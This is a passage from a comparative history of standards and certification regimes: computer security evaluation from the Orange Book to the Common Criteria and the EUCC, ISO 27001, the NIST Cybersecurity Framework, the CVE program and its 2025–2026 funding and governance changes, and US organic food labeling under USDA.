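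Other disputes arose from the wording. C2 and B1 systems had to control access to "named objects". The drafters had worked together for years and presumably knew what they meant, but the evaluators were often different people, who had to decide whether, for instance, a channel between two running programs counted as one. The drafters had also removed their examples of real systems from the final text, so evaluators had nothing concrete to compare a product with. Evaluators and vendors argued over such questions in an online forum, where a 1988 entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The forum grew to more than 2,500 entries.

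By the mid-1980s evaluators were also asking for detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, far more than the Orange Book required. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but were of no use to the engineers. The evaluators had a reasonable case, since they could not rate a system they did not understand. But this gave them the final say over both what the rules meant and how much evidence vendors had to provide.

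### A year for a rating

The *Computer Security Evaluation FAQ* (1998), from the NSA's Trusted Product Evaluation Program, which did the evaluations, estimated that a C2 or B1 evaluation took about a year after the vendor passed a readiness review. It advised holding that review eight months before the product's release, so even if everything went to plan, the rating would arrive about four months after release. The rating applied to one version in one configuration, though from the late 1980s vendors could keep a rating by analyzing their own changes under the program's supervision.

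The higher classes took much longer. In 1981, Digital Equipment Corporation began planning a kernel, the protected core of an operating system, for its VAX computers, aiming for an A1 rating. Outside customers started full trials in late 1989. By then the intended hardware was slow and expensive compared with newer models, and many customers had moved from shared machines to desktop workstations. Digital canceled the product in 1990. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, received an A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation.

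The technology also changed in ways the criteria were not designed for. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) found that no computer rated by then had been evaluated with network software, although customers would connect many of them to networks. Connecting a computer to a network could formally void its rating. The NSA had issued an interpretation of the criteria for networks in 1987, but the Council's committee thought its main section had little relevance to real networks, which mix equipment from many makers.

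The Trusted Product Evaluation Program's own equipment had the same problem. Its evaluators and vendors shared a computer that ran Multics, which had a B2 rating. In 1998 the program described it as "a very old platform" and had to put its website on another machine because Multics lacked the necessary network features.

### Few buyers

The Orange Book was written on the assumption that the government, and later banks and other companies, would pay for systems in its higher classes. By 1990 only Multics and SCOMP had completed evaluations as general-purpose systems at B2 or above. SCOMP's original version sold fewer than 30 copies. IBM did not want to continue marketing its B2 system, so it gave the system to a consulting company that Walker had founded.

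Government buyers were part of the problem. Agencies would include strong security requirements in a request for proposals, then waive or weaken them when cheaper and newer unrated products were available. Low sales kept prices high, which gave the next buyer another reason to ask for a waiver. Export controls on the top classes reduced the market further.

In 1987 a government committee required agencies that handled national security information to use systems rated C2, a policy known as "C2 by '92". There were 20 evaluations in the seven years to 1990 and 56 in the next eight. But most vendors had their standard operating systems rated at C2, so agencies could comply by buying what they would have bought anyway. The rule succeeded at C2, which required the least work from vendors, and no vendor began a new system at B2 or above.

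Commercial customers had little use for the Orange Book's central idea. Banks worried more about someone altering an account than about someone reading it, and they had no clearances to match the labels. The military also had difficulty with the rules. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried them in an email system for messages of different classifications, it found the system almost unusable. Designers could exempt certain programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened the guarantee the rules were meant to provide.

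In the Computer Security Act of 1987, Congress also kept the NSA's Trusted Product Evaluation Program from directly addressing the needs of commercial systems. The NSA had a monopoly on American ratings but no authority over the larger commercial market that vendors cared about.

### The European rivals

The NSA's center declined to evaluate foreign vendors' products. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands responded by merging their own efforts into the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), first drafted in 1990. American companies that sold in Europe then faced two evaluations and might have to show their designs to foreign officials.

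The Orange Book gave a product a single grade that covered both its security functions and the evidence that they worked. ITSEC rated the two separately. It defined ten classes of functions. The first five roughly followed the Orange Book's grades, and the others covered matters such as protection from unauthorized changes, reliable service and network security. It also defined six levels of evidence, from basic testing to formal proof. A simple device with few functions could therefore earn a high rating for evidence, which was not possible under the Orange Book.

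The National Research Council preferred this looser approach, although it warned that the many combinations might confuse buyers. It still wanted new American criteria to build on C2 and B1, to protect what vendors had already spent. The Orange Book had become costly to abandon, even though few people wanted the upper half of its ratings. In an appendix titled *The Orange Book* (1991), the council's committee called the criteria "only an interim stage".

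The United States drafted its own replacement in December 1992, then dropped it in favor of a joint text with Canada and the Europeans. The *Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings* lists six members on the editorial board. The United States, which had published the world's first criteria ten years earlier, had two of them, one from the NSA and one from NIST, and Canada, France, Germany and Britain had one each.

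### How the Common Criteria work

The board published the first version of the Common Criteria in January 1996, and it became the international standard ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999. It replaced the Orange Book and ITSEC but kept ITSEC's separation of functions from evidence. A vendor writes a "security target" that lists the product's security functions and the threats they are supposed to counter. Buyers or governments can publish a "protection profile", a standard set of requirements for one type of product, such as a firewall, and ask vendors to meet it.

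The seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how closely evaluators examine a product. At EAL1 they test its functions. At EAL4 they also study the design and some of the source code, and at EAL7 the vendor must supply formal proofs about the design. A high level therefore means the evaluators thoroughly examined whatever the vendor claimed. Windows 2000 earned EAL4 in 2002 against a profile that assumed a well-managed and non-hostile group of users, so the certificate was little evidence that the system could resist an attack from the internet.

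The new system also moved evaluations from government staff to commercial laboratories. Governments accredit the laboratories, the vendor chooses and pays one, and a national certification body reviews the result. The best-known failure of this issuer-pays arrangement is the credit rating agencies' approval of bad mortgage securities before 2008. The change relieved the shortage of government evaluators, but it also gave laboratories a reason to please the vendors. However, a laboratory cannot issue the certificate by itself, whereas a credit rating agency issues its own ratings.

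The largest gain was mutual recognition. Under an arrangement that began in 1998, member countries accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4. By 2014, according to Lipner, 17 countries carried out evaluations and nine more accepted them.

### Were certified products more secure?

Security researchers began publishing large numbers of flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, and Lipner writes that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". He cites a 2008 conference presentation from within the Common Criteria community, which is notable as an admission but is not a controlled comparison. Lipner also has a stake in the matter, since he reviewed the Orange Book, managed the VAX project that Digital canceled, and later ran Microsoft's internal program for writing secure software, an alternative to outside product evaluation.

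The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the American scheme in 2006. Since 2002, agencies had been instructed to buy evaluated security products for national security systems. FCW's *GAO: Common Criteria is not common enough* (2006) reports GAO's finding that, because evaluations took so long, agencies often could not find the products they needed on the certified list, or found only older versions. Evaluations had also been slow under the Orange Book, when the government did them itself. A Cisco manager told the magazine that the process should take six months at most, but that 10 to 18 months was common.

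Helmut Kurth, of the evaluation company atsec, defended the scheme, saying that a laboratory could complete the testing in as little as two to four weeks. That suggests that much of the delay came from elsewhere, perhaps from preparing documents and repairing products, though it affected vendors whatever its cause. The GAO credited the scheme with finding flaws before sale and improving how some vendors worked, but found that it had no performance measures to show how large these benefits were.

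That gap still makes the question hard to settle. Public statistics leave out flaws that a laboratory finds and the vendor quietly repairs, but flaws in certified products make news. Vendors who pay for certification may also differ from those who don't, and attackers spend more time on popular products.

Certification should work best for smartcard chips, which laboratories examine at high assurance levels. In 2017 researchers showed that a certified software library on Infineon's chips produced weak encryption keys, and Estonia had to suspend the certificates on roughly 750,000 identity cards until it could update them. The case shows that evaluators at a high level could miss a flaw in the function that mattered most, though one failure cannot show that certified chips are worse than others.

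The members of the Common Criteria concluded that, for ordinary commercial software, detailed examinations based on extensive design documents brought no benefit, and they moved toward narrow lists of features with specified tests. In 2014 the American scheme stated that broad evaluations of operating systems, the Orange Book's main subject, did not provide enough security to justify their cost. The same year the members lowered the limit for automatic recognition to EAL2, except for products that meet a jointly written profile.

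### Which assumptions lasted

European governments continued to use deeper examinations, especially for smartcards. The EU adopted its own Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, in January 2024, and it has applied since February 2025 in place of the separate national schemes. It has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend mainly on how skilled an attacker the evaluators imitate. Private bodies can issue "substantial" certificates, but a national authority must be involved in or approve "high" ones. A certificate normally lasts no more than five years, and its holder must watch for new flaws and deal with them.

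The scheme is voluntary. But the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security requirements for digital products, lets the European Commission make certification compulsory for a few critical types, including smartcards. As in 1987, a purchasing or market rule may do more to spread the certificates than buyers' own interest.

The EUCC keeps several assumptions from the 1980s. Governments still write criteria for products that companies design and sell, outside experts still check the vendor's claims, and the grade still reflects the depth of the examination. Ratings are still meant to rest on evidence beyond a single attack team's results, although attack testing has regained some of the importance it lost in the Orange Book.

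Three parts of the Orange Book approach did not last: the assumption that military secrecy rules suited everybody, the belief that customers would move up a single scale from C2 to A1, and free evaluation by government staff. Mandatory labels remain in some specialized systems. Schell's argument for fixed packages survives in protection profiles, which spare procurement officers from assembling requirements one by one and which the American scheme has relied on since 2014. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a practitioner's reflections for the thirtieth anniversary, calls the original packages both a strength and a problem, because they were well thought out but fitted poorly outside their intended use. Protection profiles lessen that problem because each has to suit only one type of product, such as firewalls.

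## Security management and vulnerability lists: ISO 27001, the NIST framework and CVE

A certified firewall offers little protection if the company using it keeps the factory password. The Orange Book and the Common Criteria rated products, but a company's security also depends on who may open which files, whether anyone tests the backups and what staff do after a break-in. In 1993 a British ministry and a group of large companies wrote a code of practice for such matters, which grew into the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. NIST didn't publish its Cybersecurity Framework on the same subject until 2014, but it was still widely adopted. The CVE list, which dates from 1999, gives each publicly known software flaw a number. It sets no rules for companies, but they would find it harder to do without than either ISO/IEC 27001 or the NIST framework.

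### A code of practice from Shell and the banks

The Department of Trade and Industry developed the British code with Shell, several major banks and other companies. According to *Information Security Standards*, people saw these companies as advanced in security techniques. The code described what respected firms already did, so other firms had a reason to trust it before anyone could show that it worked. The British Standards Institution (BSI) made it British Standard 7799 in 1995. The 1999 revision had two parts, a catalog of good practice and a set of requirements for certification.

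ISO/IEC 27001 still works in much the same way. Suppose a company that runs payroll for other businesses wants a certificate. It lists the information it holds, judges what could go wrong, and picks measures, called controls, to reduce the risks. It then writes a document explaining why it adopted or left out each control in the standard's list. An auditor checks that the company does what the document says, returns every year, and repeats the full audit every three years. The auditor does not try to break into the company's systems. The company chooses which part of its business to have audited, so a customer has to check the certificate's stated scope to learn whether it covers the payroll system.

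BSI published the standard and managed the certification scheme, and one of its arms was among the six certifiers listed by GIAC, which certifies security professionals. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service served as an outside check because it had to approve each certifier. In October 2000 the trade ministry withdrew its support for the British scheme, c:cure, because European guidelines for accrediting security certifiers were more widely accepted.

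### The contested fast track

By then BSI was campaigning for worldwide acceptance of its standard. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on information technology. Its fast track lets a member put an existing national standard to a vote without the usual years of drafting. BSI submitted only the catalog of good practice, which became ISO/IEC 17799 in 2000.

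SC Media's *ISO 17799* says the standard was controversial from the beginning. Some critics said the fast track left little opportunity to resolve conflicts between the British text and existing standards, and others said the text lacked technical depth. The complaint about speed was really about input legitimacy, since other countries could vote and comment on a finished British document but had no part in writing it.

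BSI had good reason to want the ISO name, because the World Trade Organization's preference for international standards does not extend to national ones. *Resilience in Technical Standardization* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023) traces that preference to a 1994 agreement. But companies that wanted a certificate had to keep using the British requirements until 2005, when ISO published its own version as ISO/IEC 27001.

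### How much of the early text survived

The topics have changed less than the wording. BSI's *Information Security* (2002) lists virus protection, business continuity, software copying, critical records, personal data and compliance reviews among the matters to control. The current edition, from 2022, still covers all six. The number of controls fell from 127 in 1999 to 93, mostly because the committee merged old ones. Only 11 of the 93 were new. According to 27kay's *ISO 27001 history*, a practitioner's account, the additions include cloud services, data masking, web filtering and secure coding.

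That continuity probably reflects both good early choices and later committees' reluctance to change what thousands of companies had built their paperwork around. Viruses are still a threat, and companies still need backups. Every revision also started from the 1999 text, so topics already in it could stay without anyone arguing for them again.

Users of ISO 27001 do at least move to a new edition when one appears. Organizations with certificates to the 2013 edition had until October 31, 2025 to pass an audit against the new one. Certificates have to be renewed, and certifiers can refuse to renew one for an outdated edition. The IETF has no similar power to make networks move to IPv6.

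### Certificates without much evidence of effect

ISO's annual survey counted about 5,800 ISO 27001 certificates in 2006 and about 71,500 in 2022. Certifiers report their figures voluntarily, so small changes from year to year mean little. The total for 2023 fell below 50,000, mainly because Chinese data were missing.

There is little evidence that ISO 27001 certification improves security. The available studies mostly compare the profits or sales of listed companies before and after certification, and their results conflict. Even consistent results would be weak evidence about break-ins. Break-in rates at certified and uncertified companies are hard to compare because companies do not report every incident. Certified companies may also keep better logs and so discover more attacks, which would make certification look less effective than it is. As with the Common Criteria, companies that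 seek certificates may differ from those that don't, which could make certification look more effective than it is. Assigning certification to companies at random would separate these effects, but nobody has run that experiment.

Certificates are commercially useful. A bank with 500 suppliers cannot inspect them all, but it can ask each one for a certificate.

### A framework that arrived late

In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. Companies could already choose from ISO/IEC 27001, guides for auditors, standards for industrial plants, and NIST's own long catalog of controls for federal agencies. Under Arthur's model, a new framework with no users should have struggled.

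The framework avoided the contest because organizations could adopt it without giving up the standards they already used. NIST wrote 98 short outcomes, grouped under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Beside each outcome, it listed the passages in existing standards that an organization could follow to achieve it. For example, the outcome on managing the identities and credentials of users and devices is listed with the matching controls in ISO/IEC 27001, the auditors' guide and NIST's own catalog. Following any of the earlier standards therefore made the framework easier to adopt. A company with an ISO certificate could adopt it in a few meetings, by writing down which outcomes it already met.

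NIST also drafted the framework openly. It asked the public for information, held five workshops around the country, published a draft in October 2013 and issued the final version in February 2014. Companies that had attended the workshops knew what to expect from the framework and had often argued for parts of it. NIST later used much the same method in its work on AI.

NIST's reputation also helped. NIST does not regulate or fine companies, so they had little to fear from working with it, and security staff already knew its guidance. But in September 2013, while the framework was being drafted, newspapers reported that the NSA had weakened an encryption standard issued by NIST, and NIST advised people to stop using the algorithm. The framework still spread. It contained no mathematics that could hide a weakness, and anyone could read it in full and judge it for themselves.

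### How many adopted it

Early reports on adoption of the NIST framework were mixed. In March 2016, two years after the framework's publication, Urrico (2016) reported on a survey under the title *Few Adopt NIST Cybersecurity Framework*. Friedman thought the framework was gaining traction because 43 percent of 338 security professionals surveyed had adopted it or planned to within a year. SC Magazine's *10% of large companies do not use any cybersecurity framework* puts those still planning to adopt it at 14 percent, which leaves about 29 percent already using it.

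JD Supra reports the reasons for adoption given in the same survey: 70 percent considered it a best practice, 29 percent said a business partner required it, and 28 percent cited a federal contract. Most adopters therefore seem to have chosen the framework voluntarily, though a sizeable minority were under outside pressure. President Trump added to that pressure in 2017 by ordering federal agencies to use the framework. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST, CIS Security Frameworks See Mainstream Adoption* reports that 84 percent used some framework and that most organizations used more than one, which would be expected if the frameworks complement each other.

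A follow-up survey of 324 decision makers found that framework adoption had stalled overall. Tenable's *Trends in Cybersecurity Frameworks and Foundational Controls* reports that only NIST's framework was still gaining users. Tenable, which sells security software, co-sponsored that survey. These figures also use a loose notion of adoption. NIST issues no certificates, so a company that has read the framework once and one that reviews all its outcomes every quarter can both say they have adopted it. None of the surveys measured whether users suffered fewer break-ins, or whether the workshops or NIST's reputation had persuaded anyone to adopt the framework.

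Commercial behavior gives some further support, since a company rarely drops its own scoring model unless customers prefer another. In 2025 the security company CYE replaced its seven-part model with the NIST framework for measuring its customers' security, as CYE's *Cybersecurity Maturity 2025* (2025) explains.

NIST released new versions of its framework in 2018 and 2024, and the 2024 version added a sixth function, governance. In 2022, two American think tanks held workshops on what AI could learn from older standards. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lesson they drew from cybersecurity was to update standards incrementally as threats change.

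### How a number becomes infrastructure

In the 1990s, every company that sold security tools had its own names for software flaws. If a hospital ran two scanners on its network, and one reported 40 flaws and the other 35, it might have had anywhere from 40 to 75 different flaws. Its staff would have had to read every description to find out.

MITRE, the research contractor that had helped with the Orange Book, began publishing the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list in 1999. Each flaw gets one number, such as CVE-2026-109618. MITRE sold no scanners, so rival vendors could use its numbers without helping a competitor. The list began with 321 entries and now has more than 300,000 (Rijo, 2026, *CVE*).

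A CVE number is useful because of what other people attach to it, since the number itself contains almost no information about the flaw. A software maker puts the number in its security notice. NIST's National Vulnerability Database files a severity score under it. Scanner companies write checks that report it, and the tools that install repairs look it up. In 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to repair certain flaws, identified by CVE number, by set dates. These organizations don't need to know how the others work, as long as they all use the same number.

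Organizations other than MITRE assign most CVE numbers. Software companies, researchers and national response teams can become numbering authorities, which issue numbers for flaws in their own area. They answer to a "Root" organization that recruits and trains them, and a Root answers to a Top-Level Root. Passbolt, a maker of password software, became a numbering authority in December 2026 and said one advantage is that it now relies less on another organization when it prepares a disclosure.

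### The funding scare of April 2025

CISA pays MITRE to run the list. On April 15, 2025, MITRE confirmed that its funding would lapse the next day, and security staff around the world learned that a system they used every day depended on one American contract. Late that night CISA used an option in the contract to extend it. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) quotes CISA as saying there would be no lapse in critical services. The extension ran for 11 months under a contract worth $57.8 million, according to CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months*. The next day MITRE thanked the security community for its support, as Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) records.

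Several alternatives appeared within weeks. People who had worked on the list announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to take it over. One of the foundation's officers, Kent Landfield, called the program "too important to be vulnerable itself" (Security Boulevard, *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program*, 2025). Luxembourg's computer incident response center, CIRCL, proposed a decentralized scheme, GCVE, whose members could issue numbers without asking a central body. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025.

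None of the three tried to replace CVE numbers. The foundation wanted to run the existing CVE list, ENISA's database shows the CVE number beside its own, and GCVE reserves part of its numbering for existing CVE entries. In May 2026 CIRCL (2026) announced that it was becoming a CVE numbering authority under ENISA.

### The list in late 2026

CISA kept the sponsorship. Energy Central's *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying*, a commentary, says that the foundation had lined up more than enough money and that CISA campaigned hard to keep the contract. CISA and MITRE then renegotiated the contract. Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, reports that the new terms remove the looming expiration date and that, according to unnamed sources, the money now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget. Congress has also considered writing CISA's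 role into law. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, described a measure planned for the annual defense bill, though by August officials were warning against rules that could limit the program's ability to adapt.

Europe gained a larger role inside the existing hierarchy. ENISA first became a Root under MITRE, and by August 2026 it supervised 20 organizations, eight of which had moved from MITRE (Bada, *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois*, 2026). In December the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported that ENISA had become a Top-Level Root, a rank that only CISA and MITRE had held (*全球僅三家！歐盟網路安全局獲CVE最高管理權限*, 2026). In April, when CISA was already preparing ENISA for the promotion, CISA was still the sole sponsor, so Europe's authority over the list has grown faster than its share of the funding.

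The quality of the entries is a separate worry. The program had published more than 67,000 new entries in 2026 by mid-September, and one forecast puts the year's total at 96,000. At that rate it adds as many entries in about thirty hours as the whole list held in 1999. AI tools that find flaws account for part of the increase. In September CISA published a plan for a "Quality Era", but Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, notes that the plan sets no targets or deadlines.

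Experts quoted in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) mostly welcomed the plan's aims but doubted its substance. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, said a large and growing share of new entries contain no machine-readable name for the affected software. Without one, the hospital's scanner may list a flaw but cannot determine on its own whether the hospital runs the affected program. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck said CISA could already measure much of what it proposes to, but doesn't publish the results.

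Brian Fox of the software company Sonatype said that people had been working around such problems for decades. That makes CVE a plausible case of harmful lock-in, since users harmed by poor entries have no alternative list. However, the evidence is testimony from practitioners, and a rival list would have faced the same surge in new flaws.

### What it would cost to leave

The payroll company could stop using the NIST framework in an afternoon. Its passwords, backups and logs would stay the same, and its staff would only need new headings for their reports. If a customer or federal contract required the framework, the company would lose that business but no other.

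A company that dropped ISO/IEC 27001 would save the audit fees and could keep every control it had adopted. But it would lose its certificate, and with it any customer whose contract requires one, unless that customer accepted a substitute such as the security reports that American accounting firms produce. The cost of leaving therefore depends on how many customers insist on the ISO 27001 certificate, and it would fall if a few large ones began accepting substitutes.

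The company could not practically stop using CVE on its own. Its suppliers' notices, its scanners and its repair tools all use CVE numbers, so it would have to translate every notice by hand, and it would gain nothing until its suppliers switched too. A network operator that wants to abandon IPv4 is in the same position, except that CVE numbers are free to use and are not running out.

The organization that issues CVE numbers is easier to replace than the numbers themselves. Eight organizations moved from MITRE's supervision to ENISA's by August 2026, and scanners could keep using the existing numbers for old flaws. If CISA's funding had stopped in 2025, the CVE Foundation could have continued the list from the next free number, if software companies had agreed to get their numbers from it.

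## Organic labeling: private certifiers and the government that absorbed them

A shopper cannot check whether a carrot is organic the way a hospital can check a CVE entry against the software on its own machines. "Organic" describes how a farmer grew the carrot, broadly without synthetic pesticides and fertilizers and with attention to the health of the soil. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) acknowledged in its final federal rule, *National Organic Program* (2000), that buyers cannot recognize organic food by sight and may not be able to recognize it by taste.

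A laboratory can find pesticide residue on a carrot, but a clean result doesn't show how the farmer grew it. Organic farmers may also use natural pesticides, so an organic carrot may carry some residue. A certifier therefore reviews the farmer's written plan, inspects the fields and records, and sometimes tests the soil. Shoppers don't see this work and will pay extra only if they trust the certifier. The higher price also gives dishonest sellers a reason to call their food organic.

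The label certifies a method and makes no promise about safety, although fear of pesticides did much to sell it.

### Farmers who certified one another

The oldest organic label grew out of lectures that the Austrian philosopher Rudolf Steiner gave to farmers in 1924. His followers in Germany registered the name Demeter as a trademark in 1928 and wrote standards for farmers who wanted to use it. In Britain, the Soil Association, founded in 1946, published its first standards in 1967. Five groups from different countries set up the International Federation of Organic Agriculture Movements (IFOAM) in 1972, and it published a common set of basic standards in 1980.

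The first American organic certification program came from a magazine, Rodale's *Organic Gardening and Farming*, which, according to Foodwise's *Organic Pioneers Reflect on 40 Years of CCOF*, began certifying farms in California in 1971. Two years later, 54 growers founded California Certified Organic Farmers (CCOF) and ran it from a dining table in Santa Cruz. Its first published standards had 13 rules. In its 2000 account of the field, USDA named CCOF as the first organization to offer certification and did not mention Rodale.

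CCOF's members were organic farmers who lost sales when others cheated, so they had good reason to go after fraud. California defined organic food in law in 1979 but provided no means of enforcement, which left groups like CCOF to take offenders to court. According to CCOF's own history, it worked with the state health department in 1988 to investigate a distributor that was selling conventional carrots as organic. In 1989 a television report on Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, frightened the public, and the number of growers CCOF certified rose from 300 to 800 within the year. The growth probably had more to do with the scare than with the quality of CCOF's inspections, but CCOF was the organization that reporters and shops knew to call.

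By 2000 the United States had 36 private and 13 state certification programs. Nearly all banned synthetic pesticides and growth hormones, and most required three years without prohibited substances before a field could qualify. They agreed less about livestock and processed food. A soup maker who bought carrots from a farm certified by one program and barley from a farm certified by another needed the two programs to accept each other's rules. Certifiers negotiated these agreements among themselves, and there were 1,176 possible pairs among the 49 programs.

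Farmers also chose and paid their certifiers, as vendors choose and pay laboratories under the Common Criteria. USDA reported that some certifiers were under pressure to keep their standards weak and their enforcement lax so that clients would not leave for a competitor. It cited Bob Scowcroft, CCOF's first executive director, who knew the business and had an interest in rival certifiers being stricter.

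### The industry asks for a law

In the late 1980s, organic businesses tried to set up a single voluntary program but could not agree on its standards. A trade association then petitioned Congress for a mandatory one, according to USDA's revised proposal, *National Organic Program* (2000). Congress passed the Organic Foods Production Act in 1990. Renckens (2020), in *Organic Agriculture*, attributes the European Union's 1991 regulation partly to lobbying by the organic movement, especially IFOAM.

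The pioneers expected a law to settle their disagreements, punish fraud and open foreign markets. France, for example, told USDA that it would rather negotiate with one national program than with dozens of certifiers.

The 1990 Act gave USDA the power to define organic food and left inspection to state and private certifiers that the department would accredit. It also created an advisory board of 15 members, including four farmers, three consumer representatives and three environmentalists. Consumers Union stressed that a synthetic substance could be added to the list of permitted materials only with the votes of two-thirds of the board, or ten members. The six consumer and environmental members could therefore block any addition by voting together.

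USDA took seven years to produce a draft, which appeared on December 16, 1997. It left open whether organic farmers could use genetic engineering, irradiation and sewage sludge, all of which the board had already rejected, and it permitted some substances the board had not recommended. The department received 275,603 comments, the most in its history, and nearly all opposed the three practices. According to a White House Domestic Policy Council paper, 47 members of the House and 31 senators signed letters of concern. Packaging World's *No 'organic' label for some foods* reports that organic marketers began building an independent certification system with stricter standards.

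The revised proposal of March 2000 banned all three practices and dropped every permitted substance that the board had not recommended. USDA maintained that no current scientific evidence showed the practices posed unacceptable risks, but it said the rule was a marketing standard and buyers clearly expected the ban. The final rule followed in December 2000 and took full effect in October 2002.

The letter writers were not a representative sample of shoppers, since people content with a draft rule rarely write to the government about it. But they included many of those most willing to pay for organic food, and a federal seal they rejected would have had little value. Although USDA had legal authority over the word "organic", it had to adopt much of the pioneers' definition to make the seal credible.

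The long argument also gave the federal rule more input legitimacy than the industry's own standards had. The Organic Trade Association published its *American Organic Standards* in 1999, and USDA considered adopting them but declined, partly because some of the industry had not helped write them and some certifiers disagreed with the result.

### What the certifiers kept and what they lost

The federal rule divided the work as follows.

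| Job | Before the federal rule | From October 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | 49 certifiers and about half the states | USDA, advised by its board |
| Certification | Private and state programs, voluntary in most states | The same programs, compulsory for most sellers with over $5,000 in yearly organic sales |
| Accreditation | Rare, since no law required it | USDA, with renewal every five years |
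| Penalties for false labels | Different in each state | Up to $10,000 per violation everywhere |

Many of the early rules survived, including the bans on most synthetic pesticides and the three-year wait. CCOF describes its standards as a foundation for the federal ones. That is the certifier's own claim, but it fits USDA's statement that it drew on existing industry standards.

Certifiers also gained customers. In the 1997–98 season only 41 percent of California's 1,526 registered organic growers were certified, and after 2002 most of the others had to be if they sold more than $5,000 of organic products a year. By 2006 CCOF was the largest certifier in the country, certifying more than 11 percent of American organic businesses.

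CCOF had to change its governance to keep its accreditation because USDA decided that growers could not oversee the program that certified their own farms. After long negotiations, CCOF moved certification into a separate company whose directors held no certificates, while the growers' association kept the name, the seal and the budget. This made the inspections more independent, though whoever controls a certifier's budget still has some influence over the certifier.

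The certifiers' largest loss came from the federal rule that bars them, once accredited, from requiring stricter practices of farmers who use their marks. Arthur Harvey, a blueberry grower and organic inspector, challenged this restriction in a lawsuit against the Secretary of Agriculture, arguing that it would suppress competition and limit shoppers' choices.

The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *Harvey v. Veneman* (2005). The 1990 Act did not mention stricter private standards, and the judges found that a uniform rule served the Act's aim of consistency. They noted that states could still adopt tougher rules with USDA's approval, and that certifiers could still make truthful claims about the products they certified.

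*The Transformation of organic regulation* (Arcuri, 2015) describes organic food as the only private labeling regime of its kind in which governments completely took over the minimum standard. Arcuri hypothesizes that such a takeover both empowers and contains private regulators. CCOF's history fits this hypothesis well, because the rule that brought certifiers thousands of clients also took away their power to write the standards. Arcuri also finds important differences between the American and European systems. In Britain, for instance, the Soil Association still requires farms that carry its symbol to meet its own standards, which are stricter than the legal minimum in several respects.

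### Synthetic ingredients

Harvey had more success with another part of his lawsuit. The 1990 Act barred processors of organic food from adding any synthetic ingredient, yet USDA's rule allowed 38 synthetic substances. The department argued that the Act was ambiguous, but the court found the text plain and struck down those provisions in January 2005. It also rejected a rule that let farmers converting a whole dairy herd use feed that was only 80 percent organic for nine of the twelve months before they sold organic milk.

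Congress amended the Act that November to permit synthetic ingredients on the official list. Harvey returned to court and argued that the amendment did not cover substances that help with processing but do not remain in the food. In *Harvey v. Johanns* (2007), the First Circuit called this reading "too clever by half" and accepted that Congress had restored the original rule. The Organic Trade Association supported the government in that appeal, whereas consumer and environmental groups had supported Harvey in 2005.

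Congress relaxed its own law within ten months, to the benefit of an industry that wanted the change, and people who think federal control diluted the standard can cite this. But the amendment did not clearly relax anything the early certifiers had required, because many of them had no rules for processed food, and CCOF wrote its first only in 1994. The 38 substances also included common ingredients such as ammonium bicarbonate, which makes biscuits rise. Without the 38, many processed foods would have lost the federal seal and dropped to the lower category, "made with organic ingredients".

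### Grain fraud and the 2024 rule

Sellers committed fraud both before and after the federal rule. In 1997 Minnesota's attorney general won a felony case against the president of Glacial Ridge Foods, who had repackaged conventional beans and grain and sold about $700,000 worth as certified organic. In a much larger case under the federal rule, Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer whose business held organic certificates, pleaded guilty in 2018 to a scheme that ran from 2010 to 2017. Prosecutors said he sold about $142 million of grain and that over 90 percent of what he marketed as organic was not organic. In 2019 a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

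Comparing a farm's sales with its acreage can expose this kind of fraud. If a good organic corn crop yields 120 bushels an acre, a farm with 1,000 certified acres can sell at most about 120,000 bushels of organic corn a year. If it sells 300,000, it must have bought or mislabeled the rest. But each buyer knows only its own purchases, and a certifier that doesn't add up the sales will miss the discrepancy. Inspecting the fields won't reveal the fraud, because the certified fields may be organic.

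The federal rule left another gap by exempting many traders from certification. *The Washington Post* reported in 2017 that 36 million pounds of ordinary soybeans had left Ukraine, passed through Turkey and arrived in California with organic papers, which raised their value by about $4 million. Harvey's lawsuit had challenged the exemption for traders who handled only sealed packages. Although these traders could still falsely describe food as organic, the First Circuit upheld their exemption in 2005 because they could not contaminate the food.

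Since March 19, 2024, USDA's Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule has required most brokers, traders and importers to be certified and every organic shipment from abroad to have an electronic import certificate. Certifiers must compare what a business buys or grows with what it sells, trace products back through the supply chain, and inspect at least 5 percent of their clients without warning each year.

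Differing state laws could hardly have imposed these checks on foreign suppliers, so the checks are strong evidence that federal control made the label enforceable. But they took effect more than 21 years after the original rule. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how common organic fraud was before 2024 or is now, so it is impossible to tell how much the new checks have helped.

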